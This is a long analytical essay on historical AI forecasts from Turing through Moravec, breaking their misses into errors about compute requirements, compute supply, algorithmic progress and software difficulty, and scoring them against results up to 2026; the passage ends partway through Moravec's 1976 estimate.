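# Computing power and difficulty in past AI forecasts: which estimates were wrong

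## The assumptions inside a dated AI forecast

A dated AI forecast is a prediction that machines will reach a stated ability by a stated year. Usually the ability is human-level AI, which most writers now call artificial general intelligence (AGI). The term roughly means a machine that can do the whole range of human intellectual work. Computer scientists, philosophers and journalists have published such forecasts since 1950, and many of the dates have passed.

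Most dated AI forecasts rest on two sorts of guess. The first is about hardware, meaning how much calculation an ability needs and when someone will be able to afford it. The second is about difficulty, meaning how much work, time or insight people will need to find suitable programs. Forecasters differ in which they emphasize. Alan Turing, in 1950, took programming to be the main obstacle, while the roboticist Hans Moravec, from 1976 on, dated human-level machines mainly by the growth of computing power. When a forecast misses, it is useful to know which guess was wrong, because many forecasters today still date advanced AI by extrapolating computing power, and any flaws in that method would affect their forecasts too.

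### Hardware terms and software terms

*Compute* is the amount of calculation a system uses. Engineers count it in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of them a single addition or multiplication, and they give a machine's speed in operations per second. (Moravec's unit of speed was MIPS, millions of instructions per second.) The numbers are so large that forecasters work in *orders of magnitude*, that is, factors of ten. GPT-3, the most advanced model of 2020, took about $10^{23}$ FLOP to train, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*

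*Training compute* is the total number of operations a developer uses once to produce a model. *Running compute* is the number of operations per second the finished model needs to operate. The two are easy to mix up. An estimate of how many operations a brain performs each second is a figure for running compute, and it isn't enough by itself to work out how many operations it would take to produce a program as capable as the brain.

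The *compute requirement* is the compute that would suffice for the stated ability. The *compute supply* is what a project can put into one system in a given year, and it depends on the price of computing, the project's spending, and how long the machines run. Supply therefore depends on more than Moore's law, the steady rise in the number of transistors on a chip. A forecaster could have projected chip prices perfectly and still have got the supply badly wrong, because cheaper computing accounts for a minor part of recent growth. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the research group updated in November 2026, training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or 0.7 orders of magnitude. *Price-performance*, the computing that a fixed sum buys, has risen 49% a year since 2023, or 0.17 orders of magnitude. Most of the rest comes from higher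 spending, with training costs climbing 3.5-fold a year. In a separate breakdown of large training runs, Epoch AI found that the runs were getting 1.53 times longer each year, while the speed of the hardware rose 1.41-fold.

*Algorithmic progress* is the factor by which better methods reduce the compute needed for a given result. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* describes it as models reaching the same capabilities with less computation. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) distinguishes price-performance, which is how many operations a dollar buys, from algorithmic efficiency, which is how much performance those operations produce. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves about threefold a year, or 0.48 orders of magnitude.

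*Effective compute* is the supply of computing power multiplied by algorithmic progress since some base year. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) estimated that the effective compute available to the largest AI experiments grew 7.5 million times between 2012 and 2018. They estimated that algorithms contributed a factor of 25, which leaves a factor of 300,000 for hardware and the money spent on it.

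The hardware needed for an ability sometimes exists before any program that shows it, and the time between the two is called the *software delay*. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) explain why this delay is hard to estimate. They distinguish grind, where people can count on effort and resources to reach the goal, from insight, where somebody first has to have a new and unexpected idea. Managers predict grind fairly well. Their example of a problem that needs insight was the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture then unproved, and it is hard to see how anyone could predict the year of its proof. They argue that most forecasters who reason from Moore's law assume AI is a matter of grind.

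### The rule and an invented example

These quantities fit together in a simple rule. The ability arrives when supply times algorithmic progress reaches the requirement, or later if a software delay comes on top. Let $R$ be the requirement with today's algorithms and $S$ the present supply. Let $g_s$ and $g_a$ be the yearly growth of supply and of algorithmic progress, both in orders of magnitude, and $D$ the software delay in years. If the rates hold steady, the wait is

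$$T = \frac{\log_{10}(R/S)}{g_s + g_a} + D$$

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, divides a distance in effective compute by the speed at which it grows. He multiplies software quality, operations per dollar and dollars spent to get the effective compute in the largest training run, so its growth rate is the sum of their growth rates. He estimates that going from AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to AI that could do all of them takes 4 orders of magnitude more effective compute. At an average speed of 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, that makes 8 years, before he allows for AI speeding up its own development. Growth slows over time in his simple model, from about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year to about 0.4 once developers can no longer raise the share of the world's AI chips that goes into one run.

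Invented numbers show the rule's behaviour best. Suppose that the requirement is a million times the present supply, a gap of 6 orders of magnitude. Supply grows by 0.2 orders of magnitude a year and algorithms add 0.1, and there is no software delay. The ability is then 20 years away. Now change one assumption at a time:

| Assumption | Gap (orders of magnitude) | Combined growth per year | Wait |
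|---|---|---|---|
| Original forecast | 6 | 0.3 | 20 years |
| Algorithms improve twice as fast | 6 | 0.4 | 15 years |
| Requirement a thousand times larger | 9 | 0.3 | 30 years |

The second and third rows show different kinds of error. The requirement and the present supply are *levels*, and an error in a level adds or removes a fixed number of years. At 0.3 orders of magnitude a year, a thousandfold error shifts the date by ten years, whether the ability is near or far. An error in a *rate* lengthens or shortens the entire wait by the same proportion, so it shifts the date by more years when the wait is longer. If the gap is 12 orders of magnitude instead of 6, the original wait is 40 years, and the faster algorithms shorten it by ten years instead of five. The thousandfold error in the requirement still shifts the date by ten years. An error in the software delay acts like an error in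 a level, because the delay is added at the end.

How far an error in the estimated compute requirement shifts the forecast date also depends on the rate of growth. Epoch AI's figures of 0.7 orders of magnitude a year for training compute and 0.48 for algorithms add up to nearly 1.2. At that rate, a thousandfold error in the requirement shifts the date by about two and a half years. People have argued at length over how many operations a brain performs, but when growth is fast, the answer affects the date less than the yearly growth rate does. Astral Codex Ten attributes the late date in Bio Anchors, Ajeya Cotra's 2020 compute-based forecast, mainly to an underestimated rate of algorithmic progress. If spending stalls and growth slows, each missing order of magnitude will again delay the date by longer.

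### What a missed date leaves open

Suppose the invented forecaster predicts an ability in 20 years and it arrives after 30. The requirement may have been a thousand times larger than the forecaster thought. Or the requirement may have been right but algorithms didn't improve at all, leaving 6 orders of magnitude to cover at 0.2 a year. Or every number may have been right, but nobody found a working program for another decade. Each explanation gives exactly 30 years, so someone who knows only the forecast and the outcome can't tell which is true. A correct date wouldn't show that the assumptions were right either. If the requirement had been a thousand times larger and combined growth had been 0.45 orders of magnitude a year instead of 0.3, the ability would have arrived in year 20 as forecast, even though two of the assumptions were far off.

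To find the faulty part of a forecast, someone has to measure each part separately, and some are easier to measure than others. Prices, budgets and machines provide a record of the supply of computing power. Researchers can estimate algorithmic progress by running an old task with new methods and counting the operations. The amount of compute an ability requires is harder to measure. While the ability is missing, the cause may be too little compute or the wrong program, and which of these is to blame is the question in dispute. Once the ability arrives, the compute used by the first successful system gives an upper limit on the requirement with that year's methods, though far less might have been enough. Armstrong and colleagues make a related point about forecasts that look like pure hardware extrapolation. A forecaster may be able to use Moore's law to predict when computers will reach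 a certain power, but the claim that this power will lead to AI is still the forecaster's own judgement.

A compute requirement also can't be interpreted until the forecaster says which algorithms it assumes. For example, AlexNet set the standard in image recognition in 2012, and Hernandez and Brown measured how much training compute later programs needed to match it. By 2019 the best one needed 44 times less. Two estimates of the compute needed for this task could therefore differ by a factor of 44 and both be correct, if they assumed different algorithms.

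A forecast will be too late if it takes its computing requirement from old algorithms and leaves out algorithmic progress. It will be too early if it adds that progress to a requirement that already assumes excellent algorithms. Estimates based on the brain are especially prone to the second mistake. The brain's operations per second aren't tied to a year or a known algorithm, so using them as a hardware requirement involves a large guess about difficulty, namely that programmers will find methods about as efficient as the ones evolution found.

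Davidson deals with this by tying his requirement to the algorithms of 2020. It is the amount of compute with which experts that year could have trained AGI, given about two to five years to experiment with it. He lists among the framework's limitations the assumption that some amount of compute, however huge, would have been enough in 2020. If the methods of the time lacked something that no amount of compute could replace, then $R$ has no finite value and the rule gives no date. The forecast then depends only on the software delay, which someone has to guess directly.

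### What forecasts can be scored against in December 2026

Some of the abilities that forecasters named are definite enough to score. Turing expected a machine to pass for human in conversation about 30% of the time by 2000. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had participants talk for five minutes with a person and a machine at once and then say which was which. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to adopt a humanlike persona, participants took it for the human 73% of the time. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* reports that the figure was 36% without the persona, still above Turing's 30%. ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, came close to that threshold at 23%, so it was never very high. Bergen now thinks that the test increasingly measures humanlikeness. That seems right, and it means the result settles Turing's forecast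 but is limited evidence about AGI.

Computers beat the world chess champion in 1997 and one of the strongest Go players in 2016. Mathematics, which early forecasters also named, came last and advanced fastest. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found working with the company's model Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes 17 million lines in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several checking programs. In 2014, Armstrong and colleagues had chosen this same problem as an example of something whose date nobody can predict. They were right about that, but the case weakens the assumption that growth in computing won't affect tasks that require insight, because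 here a person got the insight with the help of a machine that took a great deal of computing to build.

Human-level AI is much harder to score because no generally accepted test for it exists. In September 2026, after the release of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said that he personally thought "we're there", and Jensen Huang, the head of NVIDIA, said that AGI had arrived. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), from AGI Society, points out that neither named a definition or a test. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026) compares four definitions: economic value for OpenAI, efficiency of learning for the researcher François Chollet, a profile of cognitive abilities for Google DeepMind, and the acceleration of research for Anthropic. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) also uses a profile of cognitive abilities, taken from the theory behind most modern intelligence tests.

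Whether a forecast of AGI was right depends heavily on which definition the forecaster had in mind. ARC Prize, the organisation behind a series of tests built on Chollet's idea, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Its latest test uses unfamiliar games that come without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 99.9% in a set-up that preserved its reasoning between steps, and 62.7% in the standard set-up. In the first set-up, at its highest effort setting, it needed fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize still doesn't call it AGI, because the games are closed and tidy, unlike the world. The reliability required matters as much as the choice of test. According to Huxiu, GPT-6 can work alone for about 12 hours at a 50% success rate, but for only 70 minutes at 80%. A forecaster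 who had predicted "a machine that does half a day's work unaided" would therefore be right if 50% reliability is enough, but wrong if 80% is required.

People who use incompatible definitions of AGI can go on disagreeing whatever the machines do, so their dispute doesn't prove that AGI hasn't arrived. Huxiu argues that it does, because a real arrival would have ended the dispute. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, found researchers at both ends. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google dates AGI to the first machines that had language, while Joscha Bach, one of the field's pioneers, thinks a truly intelligent system shouldn't need the whole internet to learn.

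Forecasts of human-level machines for 2000 or 2010 were wrong under every definition in this dispute. Even on Agüera y Arcas's generous view, AGI arrived no earlier than the first large language models, around the end of the 2010s. The dispute does leave open how far off those forecasts were and whether forecasts for the 2020s were right.

Other predictions aren't due yet. The critic Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage drew up ten tasks for AI to complete by the end of 2027, with success on at least eight to count as strong evidence of generality. Davidson's median year for AI that could perform practically all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional is 2043. Nobody can judge that date in 2026, but the growth rates behind it can be checked against several years of data on spending, chips and algorithms gathered since he estimated them.

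## Forecasts that took programming to be the obstacle, 1950 to 1986

Turing's forecast for 2000 is unusually easy to analyze because he put numbers on most of its assumptions. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he predicted that in about fifty years a computer with a store of $10^9$ binary digits, or bits, would do well at the imitation game, his conversation test. After five minutes, the average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of correctly telling the computer from a human.

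### Turing's arithmetic

Turing based his storage figure on estimates of the brain's capacity, which then ranged from $10^{10}$ to $10^{15}$ bits. He leaned towards the low end, and he thought that people use only a small part of this capacity for the higher kinds of thinking, with visual memories filling most of the rest. He would have been surprised if the game took more than $10^9$ bits, at least against a blind opponent. That was roughly 6,000 times the capacity of the computer at Manchester, where he worked, which held about 165,000 bits. He considered $10^7$ bits practicable with the techniques of 1950 and relied on engineering advances for the remaining factor of a hundred. This was bolder than it now sounds, because a store of $10^9$ bits was still "fanciful speculation" when *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* appeared, according to *Passed the Turing Test* (2024).

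Turing saw little need for faster machines. The parts of a computer that correspond to nerve cells already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells, and he counted this as a margin of safety against losses of speed elsewhere. He also expected enough storage to become available, so he considered the problem "mainly one of programming".

Turing then priced the programming. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day himself, so he reckoned that about sixty people, working steadily for fifty years, might do the job. Counting every day of the year, that makes

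$$60 \times 50 \times 365 \times 1000 \approx 1.1 \times 10^9 \text{ digits}$$

which is almost exactly the storage he had asked for. The labour estimate therefore depends on the hardware estimate: he took the size of the store and worked out how long people would need to fill it by hand. Weekends off would cut the total to about $0.8 \times 10^9$, which hardly matters. The more serious trouble is that the sum covers writing and nothing else. It holds only "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket", as he put it, and it allows no time for finding out what to write.

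Turing was franker about that a year later in *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a talk for BBC radio. He said that programming a computer to behave like a brain was like trying to write a treatise about family life on Mars while on a desert island. The writer can't get enough paper and wouldn't know what to put on it anyway. He regarded the shortage of paper as a technical or financial matter and not knowing what to write as the deeper difficulty. He also said that the machine would probably have to be at least a hundred times as large as the Manchester computer. That is much lower than the factor of 6,000 implied by the 1950 paper, although "at least" makes the two figures consistent.

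### The child machine

Turing thought three thousand person-years of programming was too slow, so he suggested a faster method. He reasoned that an adult mind is the product of its state at birth, its education and its other experience. He supposed that a newborn's brain is like a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets. If so, programmers would have to write only the mechanism, and teaching would fill the sheets.

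In Turing's plan for teaching the machine, rewards and punishments would make it repeat some actions and avoid others. This is a slow way to pass on knowledge, because a teacher with no other way to communicate can convey no more information than the number of rewards and punishments given. The machine would therefore also need to take instructions in some language. The teacher would often have little idea of what was going on inside it. Turing had tried to teach one such machine himself, and admitted that his method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as much of a success.

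The child-machine route moves most of the work out of programming, but Turing estimated only part of the work that remained. He assumed that educating the machine would take about as much work as educating a human child, but he gave no figure for the search for a child program worth teaching. He didn't expect the first attempt to be good, and he compared the search to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. He hoped it would go faster than evolution, since an experimenter who traces the cause of a weakness can often think of a change to fix it. Only that hope connects the child machine to his forecast for the year 2000, and Turing conceded that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his views.

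### How the 1950 forecast came out

His guess about the supply of storage was excellent. *Variations of the Turing Test* (2009) points out that personal computers with 128 megabytes of main memory, about $10^9$ bits, became common around the turn of the century. The computer scientist Jim Gray made the same observation in his 1999 lecture *What Next?*, and judged that Turing had been too optimistic about machine intelligence. No program played the game well enough in 2000. As of 2009 the record holder, a chatbot called Elbot, had convinced 3 of 12 interrogators, or 25%, a little short of the 30% Turing's forecast required.

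The date when a machine first passed 30% depends on how strictly one judges. In 2014 the organisers of a contest announced a pass for Eugene Goostman, a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, after it fooled about a third of the judges. In *A Rigorous Turing Test*, Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025) object that the persona may have made the judges more tolerant of its poor conversation, and that Turing's 70% was a prediction, not the pass mark. *Who are you?* (2026) draws the same distinction. Turing's standard for a pass was that interrogators should be wrong as often with the machine as they are when a man pretends to be a woman. But the forecast should be scored against the prediction, and Goostman arguably met its wording. A safer date is 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. *Who are you?* reports that in an earlier test by Jones and Bergen, GPT-4 with its best prompt passed for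 human in 49.7% of games. Turing forecast that this would take fifty years, and it took sixty-four or seventy-three, depending on which date one accepts.

His storage requirement can be compared with the size of LLaMa-3.1-405B, a model that Jones and Bergen also tested and that passed more convincingly. Its size is known because Meta, its developer, has published its weights. It has 405 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and at 8 to 16 bits each they take up 3 to 6 trillion bits. Participants took it for the human in 56% of games when its prompt described a persona, and UC San Diego reports 38% without that prompt.

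| Store | Capacity in bits |
|---|---|
| Manchester computer, 1950 | 165,000 |
| Turing's requirement for the game | $10^9$ |
| Common personal computer around 2000 | $10^9$ |
| Encyclopaedia Britannica, 11th edition, by Turing's count | $2 \times 10^9$ |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | 3 to 6 × $10^{12}$ |
| Range of estimates for the brain in 1950 | $10^{10}$ to $10^{15}$ |

By this comparison, Turing's storage estimate was 3,000 to 6,000 times too low. But the model's size is only an upper limit on the storage needed. LLaMa can write code and answer questions about chemistry, which five minutes of small talk don't require, and Goostman convinced a third of the judges with scripted replies. $10^9$ bits may have been plenty for the threshold Turing named, but it was probably far too little for a machine that people can't tell from a person.

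The assumption about speed was further off. LLaMa does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter for every word fragment it produces, or about $8 \times 10^{11}$ operations. A 1950 machine with unlimited storage would have needed about 25 years per fragment, even at a thousand instructions a second, a generous figure for the Manchester computer. Turing based his margin of safety on a comparison of one component with one nerve cell. But the brain has billions of cells working at once, and a machine that must process them one at a time loses far more time than a thousandfold speed advantage can make up for.

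Speed also matters for Turing's child machine, because training it takes computation. The fastest computer of 2000, IBM's ASCI White, peaked at about 12 trillion operations a second, which would have been enough to run LLaMa at a conversational pace but not to train it. Even GPT-3, a smaller and weaker model, took $10^{23}$ operations to train, which would have kept ASCI White running at peak speed for more than 250 years. So programmers in 2000 couldn't have met Turing's date even with the training methods of 2020. Turing was right that teaching would replace most of the programming and that the teachers wouldn't understand what was happening inside the machine. But he was wrong to treat programming as nearly the whole problem, because the only approach known to have worked also needed much faster computers.

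Turing also gave a longer estimate in the BBC radio discussion *Can automatic calculating machines be said to think?* (Newman, Turing and colleagues, 1952). He said it would be at least 100 years before a machine stood any chance in the game with "no questions barred", as the mathematician Max Newman put it. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, the philosopher Diane Proudfoot takes this as his real view and calls it a myth that he expected a machine to pass by about 2000. The two estimates don't conflict, because the estimate of about 2000 concerned a five-minute game that the machine may lose 70% of the time, while the 100-year estimate concerned a game without restrictions.

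Results from longer games are less clear. Temtsin and colleagues, including Proudfoot, set no time limit, and in 37 games against GPT-4-Turbo only one participant picked the wrong player. They suspect that the five-minute limit explains the earlier passes. It can't explain all of them, because Jones and Bergen later ran 15-minute games in which interrogators correctly identified LLaMa only 44% of the time and GPT-5 only 41%, both with a persona. GPT-4-Turbo is older than GPT-5, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the time limit. Still, Turing's 1952 forecast looks too cautious, by about as much as his 1950 forecast was too hopeful, because a machine needs only "any chance" of passing before 2052 to prove it wrong.

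### Twenty person-months at Dartmouth

McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955), who gave artificial intelligence its name, agreed with Turing that programming was the obstacle but were much more optimistic about overcoming it. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, they wrote that the computers of the day might be too slow and have too little memory to simulate many of the brain's higher functions, but that the major obstacle was "our inability to write programs taking full advantage of what we have".

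One of the four signatories, Nathaniel Rochester, had designed the IBM 701, which had 73,728 bits of memory. That is less than a ten-thousandth of what Turing had thought necessary five years earlier. Armstrong and colleagues argue in *AI prediction case study 1* that anyone who thought such machines could be intelligent was assuming that most of the brain's processing is wasted. They add that in 1955 this assumption was neither obviously wrong nor obviously right. The organisers never stated it, and they did not estimate how much capacity a program would need if it took full advantage of the machine.

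In the 1955 Dartmouth proposal, John McCarthy and three colleagues asked for ten men for two months. They thought that a carefully chosen group could make "a significant advance" on at least one of several problems: using language, forming abstractions, solving problems that only people could then solve, and getting machines to improve themselves. They did not promise human-level AI by September, though people sometimes suppose they did. Their request amounts to an estimate of twenty person-months for a good start, compared with Turing's estimate of three thousand person-years for the finished program.

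Armstrong and colleagues think the organisers' optimism was reasonable for its time. Computers were already doing mathematics that only highly skilled people could do, and nobody had reason to suspect that parsing an English sentence was so much harder. The organisers had also built their careers on turning messy problems into simple models and then improving the models, and language looked like another problem of that sort. At a conference in 2006, John McCarthy, who had led the project, said the workshop had disappointed him because AI was harder than they had thought.

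### Simon and Minsky

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, whose program for proving theorems in logic was among the first in the field, came closest to saying outright that existing hardware was good enough. In a 1957 talk quoted by Conversable Economist, they said that intuition, insight and learning no longer belonged only to people, and that "any large high-speed computer can be programmed to exhibit them also". They predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, discover and prove an important new theorem, and write music that critics took seriously, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of programs. They based this timescale on the speed of recent research, which they admitted had produced very few working examples, and gave no figures for computer memory, speed or cost.

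The outcome is clearest for chess, which took forty years instead of ten. IBM's Deep Blue benefited from many doublings of computing power during that time. The forecast failed, but the claim about large high-speed computers was not properly tested, since nobody has shown that a 1957 machine could not have played champion chess with a good enough program.

In his best-known forecast, from 1960, Simon said that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do. Muehlhauser (2016), who reread the early forecasts in context for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, thinks people overstate this one. He doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because Simon went on to say that workers would keep their greatest comparative advantage in jobs on rough terrain, some kinds of unprogrammed problem solving, and services that depend on meeting people face to face.

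Simon distinguished what machines would "technologically" be able to do from what people would "economically" go on doing. His economic forecast was moderate, but this context softens the technological forecast less than it might seem to. Comparative advantage determines which jobs it pays to leave to people, and people would have some even if machines could do every job. The technological forecast set a date of 1980 for machines that could do any work, and it was wrong.

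The forecasts Marvin Minsky actually made are vaguer than his reputation suggests. In 1961, aged 33, he said that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime", and he died in 2016. In 1967 he wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. Neither forecast included a hardware figure, but at a panel discussion in 1961 he said it was possible, although he doubted it, that the IBM 704 could be as intelligent as a man in fairly broad areas if it only had a larger memory. A Samsung phone of 2015 is about 2.9 million times faster than a 704. Minsky was also willing to bet that the 704, properly programmed, would read printed letters faster than a person. He did not say when anyone would write the program, and John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Labs, asked him, "how long do we have to wait? Will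 I live so long?"

*Life* magazine reported in 1970 that Minsky expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being in three to eight years. Muehlhauser gives good reasons to exclude this well-known quotation when scoring past forecasts. Minsky denied saying it, wrote a long rebuttal, and in a later interview called the words made up. Bert Raphael, who had spent a lot of time with the journalist, said that many of the article's direct quotations were imaginary or badly out of context. The journalist also called Turing "Ronald", misspelled the name of the robot he was writing about, and described it as almost fit to explore the moon when it could barely get down a straight corridor. Minsky may still have said something similar, but the article is too unreliable to be evidence of what he assumed.

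### Good's price tag

I. J. Good, a mathematician and cryptologist, was the only one of the three early optimists to name a sum of money. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, if anyone managed it within a century. That gives a range of about 1972 to 1989. He expected an explosion of further improvements once a machine was good enough to design a better one, "say at a cost of $100,000,000".

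By 1962 Good had settled on a date of 1978 and a cost of $10^{8.7 \pm 1.0}$ dollars, or roughly 500 million, with a range of 50 million to 5 billion. He thought the main problem was to build or program something with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, because evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby but only about a million of those years to develop the human form. He expected a machine with a baby's potential to cost many times more than the lizard, and one with the baby Newton's potential to cost only a small percentage more than that. On this view, programmers would need new ideas to reach the lizard stage, and the project would mostly need money after that.

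This forecast is more carefully structured than anything in Simon or Minsky, because it separates the cost of the machine from the date and gives an error range for both. But in the passages Muehlhauser quotes, Good says that both figures are guesses, and he bases neither on a count of operations or a trend in prices. In 1965 he thought it more probable than not that an "ultraintelligent machine", one far better than any person at every intellectual activity, would exist before the end of the century. In 1970 he expected it around 1994, give or take ten years. His central date had moved about fifteen years later in eleven years, and even the end of the last range, 2004, passed without such a machine. His price estimate can't be judged until people agree on which machine it should apply to.

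### Einsteins and person-years

McCarthy told a journalist in 1977 that AI needed conceptual breakthroughs. He put the requirement at "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins coming first, and believed it would take five to 500 years.

In the joke, the Einsteins stand for ideas and the Manhattan Project for organised labour. The serious claim is that the ideas must come first, because a large staff is no use until somebody knows what they should build. McCarthy's interval is wide for the same reason. It covers two orders of magnitude, and no outcome before the late 25th century could have shown that it was too short. Disappointment may have led him to this view. Moravec later wrote that McCarthy had founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 with the aim of building a fully intelligent machine within a decade, and Muehlhauser found no trace of the "five to 500" line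 before 1977. Others had lowered their hopes sooner. In a 1972 survey of computer scientists, 42% expected adult human-level machines to be more than fifty years away.

Douglas Lenat treated the problem almost entirely as one of labour. In 1984 he began Cyc, a project to write down by hand the common-sense knowledge that other programs lacked, such as the fact that dead people stay dead or that water makes things wet. In 1986 he estimated that the job would take around 250,000 rules and 350 person-years, about a ninth of the labour Turing had expected from his sixty workers. By the late 2010s the project had taken well over a thousand person-years, and Cyc contained more than 20 million rules and assertions. Companies found uses for it, but it never gave a machine anything like a person's common sense.

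An estimate in person-years is only as good as its count of the work to be done, even if it looks more solid than an estimate in Einsteins. Lenat's staff wrote many times the number of rules he had planned for and were still far from finished, which suggests that the number of rules was the wrong thing to estimate. Computers also became enormously faster over those three decades, so it is hard to blame the result on a shortage of hardware.

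### What Dreyfus and Shannon thought was missing

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus was among those who doubted that the programs would take only a few more years. He attacked the field in a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation, comparing AI research to alchemy. He thought the programs of the day could not deal with ambiguity in language, use context, or do what people do unconsciously when they recognise an object. He had also noticed a pattern of early success, grand claims, unexpected difficulties and disappointment, and expected it to continue.

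Armstrong and colleagues, in *AI prediction case study 2*, find this astonishingly perceptive for 1965, especially from an outsider. Muehlhauser, who had expected to side with Dreyfus's critics, reached the same opinion after reading the report. Dreyfus was wrong about the remedy. He thought that computers might be close to the limit of their abilities, that nobody could work directly towards intelligent machines, and that in the long run people should think about non-digital ones. Muehlhauser partly defends him, arguing that Dreyfus often wrote "digital computer" when he meant one programmed with the rule-based techniques of his time. On that reading, Dreyfus was largely right. But his call for non-digital machines is hard to read that way, and the models that now handle ambiguous sentences well run on digital chips.

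Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had signed the Dartmouth proposal. By 1961 he was describing attempts to simulate thought as a "qualified success". At the panel where Minsky and Pierce argued, he said that a computer can imitate any machine that someone describes to it in full detail, but that nobody could describe the brain that way. He added that a machine usually becomes much slower when it imitates another, which Turing's margin of safety did not account for. Computers did one small step at a time, while the brain seemed to have a large share of its cells active at once.

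Shannon suspected that efficient machines for tasks such as recognising patterns and translating languages would need a different organisation. Groups of components would perform each function together, and no single component would have a simple, describable job. This is a fair description of the neural networks behind today's language models. He warned that such a design might be very difficult to invent. He was less worried about hardware. He expected engineers to soon shrink components as drastically as they had in moving from vacuum tubes to transistors, so if someone solved the theoretical problem within a few years, the components to build the machine would probably be available.

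Two years later Shannon repeated the point with numbers. He put the brain at some ten billion neurons (the modern count is 86 billion) and the simulated networks of the time at a few thousand at best. He wrote that even with ten billion circuit elements available, nobody would know how to connect them. He expected remarkable advances in the next ten or twenty years from programs that use rules of thumb, and nothing spectacular from simulated neurons unless neurophysiology had a breakthrough. Shannon was right about the kind of machine and sceptical about the timing, but he gave no date that anyone could check. Most early publications on AI give no timetable, and the forecasts that people remember come from the minority that do.

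### Programs that nobody could have tested

Turing stated the storage, speed and amount of labour he assumed would be needed, Good stated a price, and Simon and Minsky implied that existing machines, or slightly larger ones, would be enough. These texts can't show how long the programming would have taken on adequate machines, because programmers never had such machines to try their programs on.

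Programming and computing power are also harder to separate as obstacles than the forecasters supposed. A programmer discovers whether an idea works by running it, and an idea that needs a great deal of computing looks like a bad idea on a small computer. In 1984, for example, Minsky and the AI researcher Roger Schank argued that the expert systems companies were then buying, programs that imitate a specialist's decisions in a narrow field, rested largely on twenty-year-old programming techniques that had become practical because computing had become cheaper. An observer in 1965 would have blamed programming for the lack of useful expert systems, and would have been at least partly wrong. Minsky and Schank still thought that significant advances had to wait for breakthroughs in programming. The later history of Cyc, which had decades of ever cheaper computing ahead of it, supports their view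 for hand-written rules.

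## Moravec's forecasts from computing power, 1976 to 2004

As a doctoral student at Stanford in the 1970s, Hans Moravec was trying to make a wheeled cart steer by television camera, and his program took several minutes to process each picture. He concluded that the main obstacle to AI was that computers were far too slow. For the next thirty years he predicted when machines would reach human level by estimating how much computing a brain does and when someone could buy that much. His thesis adviser, John McCarthy, believed that existing computers were fast enough. Huxiu's *40年前他最早预测对了AI的发展，最近他终于又说话了* (2026), which retells an interview Moravec gave that year, reports that this disagreement was his main reason for writing for the public.

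In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec described how his estimates had changed. The table combines his account with what he published at the time. Every date in it is for hardware.

| Forecast made | Requirement (operations per second) | Machine | Spending | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974, as he recalled it in 2004 | $10^{12}$ | A million linked microprocessors | A few billion dollars, an Apollo-scale effort | About 1984 |
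| 1976 | About $10^{12}$ | Linked processors equal to a million PDP-10s | $1 million | About 1986 |
| Late 1970s, as he recalled it in 2004 | $10^{12}$ | Supercomputer | An effort like the weapons laboratories' | About 2000 |
| 1988 | $10^{13}$ | Supercomputer | $10 million | Before 2010 |
| 1988 | $10^{13}$ | Personal computer | $1,000 | By 2030 |
| 1998 | $10^{14}$ | Home computer | $1,000 | Before 2030 |

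Between the first row and the last, the forecast date moves about 45 years later. The computing requirement grew a hundredfold, and the budget shrank from a few billion dollars to a thousand dollars, a factor of a few million. If computing per dollar grows by 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, the larger requirement adds 10 years and the smaller budget adds about 32. So most of the delay came from Moravec no longer expecting anyone to pay for a big machine.

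### A million PDP-10s

The PDP-10, the standard computer in AI laboratories in the 1970s, ran at about 1 MIPS. In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, Moravec (1976) estimated in two ways how far its computing power fell short of a brain's.

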